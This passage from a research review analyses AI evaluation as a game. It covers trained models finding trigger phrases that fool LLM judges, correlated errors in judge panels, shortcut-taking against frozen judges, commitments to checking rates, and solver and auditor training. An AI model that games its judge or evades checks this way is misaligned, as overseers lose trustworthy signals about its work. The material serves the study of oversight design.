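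When the judge was weaker and could not reason before answering, the critic often made up quotations from the solution. In this setting, letting the model reply to the critic helped the judge and improved accuracy. A critic therefore reduces the model's ability to trigger errors but adds a second player that can trigger them. The researchers don't know exactly why the judge stayed more accurate, and they tested only problems with definite answers.

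They suspect that a model trained strongly against any fixed source of reward will find the flaws in that source unless something in the process prevents it. The leaky programming tests are a partial counterexample, at least over 800 steps.

### Why more judges add little

If judges' errors were independent, using a panel would be an easy way to reduce them. With nine judges that were each wrong 20% of the time, the majority would be wrong only 2% of the time. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine language models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. For each pair, the answer chosen most often by 100 people counted as correct.

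Suppose there are k judges, each with errors of variance v, and the correlation between any two judges' errors averages φ. The variance of their average error is then v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. A panel of n independent judges would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In the main test, φ was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% if the errors had been independent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with an expected number of less than one if the errors had been independent.

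Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings, because the people often disagreed too. But Kohli found a similar number of effective votes when the judges compared pairs of AI answers. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

Training against a panel could make its errors more correlated, because the model gains most from outputs that fool the majority at once. Kohli's sentences, by contrast, were fixed texts that nobody had written to fool the judges. The stock openings in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* worked on judges from several companies, so a single trigger can fool several judges. A panel should still help against a trigger that affects only one or two of its members. Gupta and Joshi note that studies of how to combine correlated judges have not tested their methods in training.

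### Could extra actions repair the theory?

We could extend the verdict game by giving the model a separate action for each type of shortcut, each with its own chance of acceptance. If A_0 is the acceptance rate for honest work and A_t the rate for shortcuts of type t, a model that optimises perfectly works honestly only if A_0 − A_t is at least k/R for every type. The judge's average detection margin then no longer decides the outcome, as with the convincing explanations in the original game.

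For a model trained with a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour, suppose that acceptance is worth 1 and that honest work takes no extra effort. The odds of choosing a shortcut of type t over honest work are then

(d_t / d_0) exp(λ(A_t − A_0))

where d_t and d_0 are the model's default probabilities for the two. Suppose the model starts with one use of a fully reliable trigger for every thousand honest attempts. If the judge accepts 90% of honest work, λ has to reach about 69 before the trigger is as common as honest work. If the task is so hard that the judge accepts only 20% of honest attempts, a λ of about 9 is enough.

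This version explains why rare or unreliable triggers often go unused, and why hard tasks are riskier. It needs the default because the plain logit rule is sensitive to how actions are counted. Under that rule, a single shortcut with the same payoff as honest work has a probability of 50%. Counting ten wordings of the shortcut as separate actions raises their combined probability to 91%, even though the task is the same.

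This repair probably isn't enough. A developer has to know the types of shortcut in advance, and few would have listed empty answers or the words "Thought Process:". Adding an action after a model has discovered it will always produce a fit, so Haile and colleagues' objection to close fits applies again. The repair also leaves the judge's errors unexplained, because the theory now takes the judge's measured acceptance rate for each type as given and no longer uses the judge's stakes and precision.

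The formula also fits the results for the three-word phrases poorly. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" both guaranteed full reward, and their conditional advantages were almost equal. The first was about twice as common before training, so for the same λ and the same honest accuracy, its odds after training should be about 2.3 times as high. If the first phrase ended up in 98% of answers, the second should have reached about 95%. But the model trained with "let me verify" got 89% of its answers right and gave correct solutions without the phrase. The result seems to depend on whether the trigger or honest arithmetic spreads first, which a formula for the final balance leaves out. Gupta and Joshi say that nobody has yet developed a theory of training with triggerable errors comparable to Rad and colleagues' theory for random ones.

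## Do the evaluator and the model reach an equilibrium?

A language-model judge usually keeps the same weights throughout a training run, so only the model being trained adapts. Training therefore produces a noisy response to the judge's fixed errors, not a quantal response equilibrium, in which both sides respond to each other.

The noise in that response comes from the training method. Many developers subtract a penalty from the model's reward, equal to a weight β times the relative entropy between the model's current answer probabilities and those of the starting model. This is the same trade-off that earlier produced the logit rule with a default, so at the optimum the model follows that rule, with the starting model as the default and λ equal to 1/β. A penalty weight of 0.02, for example, gives a λ of 50. The developer chooses this λ, so it doesn't measure how careless the model is.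 With no penalty, the rule describes a perfect optimiser, although real training usually stops well before that point.

A frozen judge can be badly out of date by the end of training. The inattentive rater from the checking game has a precision of 1 and checks 5% of the time by default. When 5% of outputs are shortcuts, this rater checks about 2% of all outputs. Suppose a developer trains a judge to imitate the rater, freezes it, and then trains a model against it with β = 0.1. If the model gains 1 from a shortcut and loses 4 if caught, it ends up taking shortcuts more than 99% of the time. At that rate, the human rater would check about half of the outputs, but the judge still checks 2%.

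### When two trained models reach an equilibrium

Two models that train against each other with penalties like this can reach a quantal response equilibrium. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) explains that a logit equilibrium is also the Nash equilibrium of a modified game in which each player earns a bonus for choosing more randomly. That bonus is equivalent to a penalty for departing from a default of choosing every action with equal probability.

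Developers already use a game of this kind. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, two copies of a model answer the same question. A preference model, trained on human comparisons, estimates the probability that people would prefer one answer to the other, and each copy is trained to raise that probability for its own answer. The preference model can represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of Bradley–Terry scores can do.

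With a penalty for departing from the starting model, this game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both copies behave identically. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as the quantal response equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets up the same game for a range of questions at once. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) proves that one training method reaches the equilibrium quickly, but the proof assumes the model can adjust the probability of each answer separately. In a real language model, changing one answer's probability also changes many others.

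However, both players here write answers, and the preference model that judges those answers stays fixed. If that model overrates confident answers, the equilibrium will contain too many of them.

Whether other pairs of learners reach an equilibrium depends on the game. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, studied players who gradually learn what each action earns and choose by the logit rule. They proved that in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, these players reach the same quantal response equilibrium wherever they start. This still holds if the gains and losses cancel only after rescaling each player's payoffs. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) proves convergence for games in which all the players are in effect improving one shared objective.

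*Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of games, but only if the bonus for randomness is large enough, which makes the equilibrium too noisy to be close to a Nash equilibrium. The proof also assumes that each player knows exactly how well its current behaviour performs.

### An evaluator that commits first

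An evaluator can also announce a checking rate in advance and keep to it. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (2015) describes the general case, in which a leader publicly commits to a strategy and a follower then responds. Committing never makes the leader worse off, because it can always commit to its Nash strategy, and it can often do better with another.

In the Nash equilibrium of the programming game at the start, the rater checks 40% of the time, the model takes shortcuts 25% of the time, and the rater earns 3 points on average. If the rater instead commits publicly to a checking rate just above 40%, a model that optimises perfectly stops taking shortcuts. The rater then earns 4 points for each right verdict, minus about 0.4 for the effort of checking, which leaves about 3.6. Without the commitment, this outcome wouldn't last, because a rater who never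 finds a shortcut would stop checking.

If the model follows the logit rule, the rater should announce a higher rate. The table shows the best announcement for each precision, calculated from the payoffs of the programming game.

| Model's precision (λ) | Best checking rate to announce | Shortcuts | Rater's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 78% | 13% | 3.11 |
| **2** | 67% | 6% | 3.25 |
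| **5** | 55% | 2% | 3.41 |
| **20** | 45% | under 1% | 3.54 |
| **Infinite** | 40% | 0% | 3.60 |

Without commitment, a rater who makes no mistakes would earn 3 points in every row, and 25% of outputs would be shortcuts. Commitment therefore helps against a noisy model too, though less than against a precise one.

The rater loses more by overestimating the model's precision than by underestimating it. If the rater announces 40% and the model's precision is 5, the model takes shortcuts half the time and the rater earns only 2.4. If the rater announces 55% and the model is a perfect optimiser, the rater still earns 3.45.

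*Beyond Best Response* (2026) examines this limit for general games with a leader and a logit follower. As the follower becomes more precise, the leader's best possible payoff approaches what it could earn against a perfect optimiser, under a mild condition about ties. The best strategy to announce may still remain quite different from the best one against a perfect optimiser, but in the programming game the two strategies converge.

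A developer may not know how much a model gains from a shortcut. *Actions Speak What You Want* (2023) develops a method for learning a follower's payoffs from its logit choices. In the programming game, the developer would need to observe the model at only two checking rates. The logarithm of the odds of a shortcut is λ(g − Ly), where g is the gain from a shortcut, L the loss if caught and y the checking rate. If the model takes shortcuts 50% of the time at a checking rate of 40%, and 27% of the time at 60%, then λL is 5 and λg is 2. The developer can then predict the shortcut rate at any other checking rate, as long as the model does not discover new kinds of shortcut.

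Assuming that the evaluator can commit to a policy can also give implausible results. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a customer who pays an AI provider by results, because the provider could secretly use a cheaper model. After a rough first evaluation, the customer can pay for a detailed inspection. If the customer can commit to inspecting at random, there is no best contract. The customer can always halve the chance of inspection and double the payment for a good result, which saves on inspections and leaves the provider's incentives unchanged.

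Saig and colleagues prove that either of two restrictions restores a best contract. One is that the customer cannot commit to an inspection rate, so the customer must be indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting whenever the contract relies on random inspection. The other is that an inspection can only lower the payment. Logit noise would not solve the problem, since the logit rule also depends only on expected payments.

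Developers are well placed to commit to checking outputs, because software can randomly select which ones to check. A contractor who decides alone whether to read an output carefully can't credibly make a similar promise.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues at Princeton let both sides adapt. A solver answers a question and an auditor decides whether to challenge the answer. In their basic game, the mixed equilibrium is

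aligned answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

audits = solver's gain from misbehaving / (reward for passing − reward after being caught)

For example, if the auditor gains 1 from a catch, loses 0.1 on every audit and loses another 0.5 on a false alarm, 60% of answers are aligned. If the solver gains 0.5 by misbehaving and loses 2 when caught, the auditor challenges 25% of answers.

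A developer can place this equilibrium anywhere by changing the rewards, but training may not lead there. As in the checking game, each player keeps reacting to the other, so they can circle the equilibrium without getting any closer to it. The two models may also be too limited in ability to reach it. The developer would most like good answers with no audits, but that outcome is not an equilibrium as long as the solver gains anything from misbehaving.

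Agarwal and colleagues therefore changed the rewards during training. Both players started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model. The solver either wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The auditor then either wrote one test that the program should fail if it had a bug, or declined to challenge the program. In each of 80 rounds, the solver trained for 75 steps against a fixed auditor, then the auditor trained for 75 steps against a fixed solver.

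Before each round, a controller picked one of eight sets of rewards. Afterwards, it scored the results on separate problems. A correct program that the auditor did not flag was worth 1, a bug that it caught 0.5, a refusal to answer 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an undetected bug −1. The controller favoured sets that had recently led to high scores but kept trying the others.

| Training method | Wrong attempts, as a share of all responses |
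|---|---|
| **Before training** | 0.619 |
| **Changing rewards** | 0.286 |
| **Fixed rewards of 0 or 1** | 0.608 |
| **Fixed default rewards** | 0.598 |
| **Solver trained alone** | 0.622 |

The fall is large, but each row after the first comes from a single training run, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. The controller's choices also may not have mattered. The controller used each of the eight sets of rewards between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. Rotating the rewards at random might have worked just as well, but the main comparison doesn't include a run that tests this.

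Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. Two of the eight reward sets gave a higher reward for declining than the default did. The solver declined selectively. When the researchers forced the trained solver to answer the problems it had declined, 86% of its programs were wrong, compared with 58% when they forced it to answer every problem. By contrast, a solver trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for declining did so 97.5% of the time.

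On 400 new programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards made wrong attempts on 57%, compared with 84% for the solver trained with fixed rewards of 0 or 1. But it declined so often that it solved fewer problems, and it scored lower than the untrained model on the researchers' scale. The balance it had learned between answering and declining did not suit these harder problems.

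With fixed default rewards, the auditor almost stopped auditing rather than cycling with the solver. Partway through training, it was declining to challenge 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to correct programs becoming more common, which left too little reward for inspecting. However, about 60% of the solver's responses on the separate problems were still wrong attempts, so the auditor had many errors left to catch. It may have been too poor at writing tests to gain from challenging, since it lost 2 points for an invalid test and earned only 1 for a successful one. It may also have challenged so rarely that training had almost no successful challenges to reinforce.

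The results with changing rewards also don't show that the players reached an equilibrium. When the researchers paired solvers and auditors from different stages of training, later solvers did better with almost any auditor, but the auditors' average contribution peaked about a quarter of the way through training and then fluctuated. In another comparison, changing the rewards 40 times worked better than changing them 80 or 160 times with about the same total training, which suggests that the players needed time to adapt to each set of rewards.

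### Would noise stop the cycle?

In the checking game, noise of the quantal response kind does stop the cycle if both sides adjust gradually. Write u for the logarithm of the odds that the model takes a shortcut, and v for the logarithm of the odds that the rater checks. In the learning process that Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, analyse, these change over time according to

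du/dt = g − Ly − u/λ

dv/dt = bs − c − v/λ

where s is the shortcut rate, y the checking rate, b the rater's gain from a catch and c the cost of checking. The payoff terms drive the players around the cycle. The last term in each equation pulls that player back towards choosing at random. When both rates of change are zero, u equals λ(g − Ly) and v equals λ(bs − c), which is the logit rule.

The last terms shrink the area of any region of starting points at a rate of 1/λ for each player. Without them, the area would stay the same as the region moves around. A repeating loop would enclose a constant area, so no loop can exist, and the players spiral in to the equilibrium. One noisy player is enough to rule out a loop in this game, but Leonardos and colleagues point out that in larger networks of players, cycles can continue unless everyone is noisy.

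Players who adjust in large steps can still overshoot. Suppose that in each round, both players move part of the way towards their noisy responses at the same time. The table shows the largest step at which they return to equilibrium after a small disturbance, with b = 4, c = 1, g = 1 and L = 4. These figures come from the equations, not from an experiment.

| Precision (λ) of both players | Shortcuts at equilibrium | Checking at equilibrium | Largest step that settles |
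|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 26% | 51% | 100% |
| **2** | 21% | 42% | 56% |
| **5** | 21% | 32% | 13% |
| **10** | 23% | 28% | 3.5% |

So precise players need to learn slowly. A developer who retrains a judge only occasionally, but thoroughly, is taking large steps.

The kind of noise also matters. A penalty for departing from the starting model makes the equilibrium more stable because it pulls behaviour back to a fixed point. Sampling varied answers during training does not create this pull, and neither do random mistakes in the verdicts, which only weaken the training signal. In a version of the Princeton game with a noisy judge, the effect of the penalty for misbehaving is multiplied by the judge's detection margin. A margin of 0.5 therefore doubles the auditing needed to deter the solver, which moves the equilibrium but does not make it more stable.

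Agarwal and colleagues gave zero weight to the penalty for departing from the starting model, so their experiment lacked this source of stability. A positive weight might also have kept the auditor from giving up, by preserving some of its original tendency to challenge programs. The proofs cover simple learners and small games, so it is unknown whether a positive weight would work in large models.

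A stable equilibrium can still be a bad one. In the table above, more than a fifth of outputs are shortcuts at every precision. In the verdict game, training that starts with too many shortcuts can lead to the equilibrium where every output is a shortcut.

Language models can also adapt without changing their weights, by reading the record of earlier rounds. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured regret, which is how much worse a player did over time than if it had made the best fixed choice in every round. Models playing repeated games often had low regret, and equilibria emerged from their play, but GPT-4 failed to keep its regret low in some simple cases. In general, low regret guarantees only that average play approaches a form of correlated equilibrium, in which one player's choices can depend on the other's.

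### When the two sides' choices are linked

Quantal response equilibrium assumes that the players' random choices are independent. This may be wrong when the model and the judge are both language models, particularly copies of the same one. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks, 5% of the model's outputs are bad, and the judge misses 5% of the bad ones. On hard tasks, both figures are 50%. Averaged over tasks, both are 27.5%, so if the errors were independent, 7.6% of outputs would be undetected failures. The actual share is 12.6%, because the judge tends to fail on the same tasks as the model.

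Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, try to allow for such links by starting from the correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In this setup, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. The mediator is only a way of describing the distribution, so the players don't need a real one.

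The new concept permits some gain from disobeying. Let ρ(a, b) be the probability that player 1 takes action a and player 2 takes action b, and let u_1 be player 1's payoff. For every alternative action a′,

Σ ρ(a, b) [u_1(a′, b) − u_1(a, b)] ≤ γ_a

where the sum runs over player 2's actions. The slack γ_a is the largest gain that player 1 may pass up, on average, by sticking to action a. Player 2 faces the same kind of limit. Many distributions usually satisfy all the limits, so the theory picks the most random one, which is always unique. With no slack, the result is a correlated equilibrium, and with enough slack, every combination of actions becomes equally likely.

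Zhao and colleagues compared this with the logit version of quantal response equilibrium on 12 two-by-two games that people had played in an earlier experiment. They also collected 201,600 decisions in the same games from six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5. They measured fit by the relative entropy between the observed and predicted frequencies, with lower values indicating a better fit.

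| Players | Correlated version | Logit version |
|---|---|---|
| **Two people** | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| **Two AI models** | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| **A person and an AI model** | 0.100 | 0.089 |

The correlated version also did better in 111 of 147 comparisons between pairs of models in games with more actions, while the logit version did better in 24 and the other 12 were undecided. With three players, the correlated version did better in all 56 comparisons. The logit version tended to do better when play was highly concentrated. In one game, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini chose a single pair of actions 98% to 99% of the time. A theory that picks the most random distribution has trouble matching such play.

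These results provide little evidence about whether language models' choices are linked. Each model decided in a separate conversation, with no history and no information about its opponent, and some pairs combined decisions that the researchers had collected separately. The models therefore could not coordinate, and any real link would have to come from something like a shared order of the options in the prompt. No person played against a model either. Zhao and colleagues multiplied the human and model choice frequencies together, which makes the choices independent by construction and favours the logit version.

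Most of the advantage may come from extra parameters. In a two-by-two game, the correlated version has four slacks, one for each action of each player, while the logit version as fitted to the human data has one precision. The data for each game contain only three independent frequencies, because the four frequencies must add up to 1. The extra parameters do not guarantee a good fit, as the figure of 0.235 for pairs of AI models shows, but they make a good fit less impressive. Zhao and colleagues also tested simpler versions on the human data.

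| Theory | Adjustable numbers per game | Average distance from the human data |
|---|---|---|
| **Logit version** | 1 | 0.0093 |
| **Correlated, one slack for everyone** | 1 | 0.0072 |
| **Correlated, one slack per player** | 2 | 0.0057 |
| **Correlated, one slack per action** | 4 | 0.0040 |

When each version has one adjustable parameter, the correlated version is still closer to the data on average. But it fits better in only six of the 12 games, while the logit version fits better in five and they tie in one. These comparisons all use the same data to set the parameters and measure the fit, so Haile and colleagues' objection applies to them. A stricter test would estimate the slacks in some games and use them to predict behaviour in others.

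For evaluators, the test would also need paired data. Researchers would have to record, for each task, whether the solver's output was bad and whether the judge passed it. They would then have to compare judges that share a base model with the solver against judges that don't. Grouping tasks by difficulty would help separate blind spots the judge and solver share from tasks that are hard for everyone.
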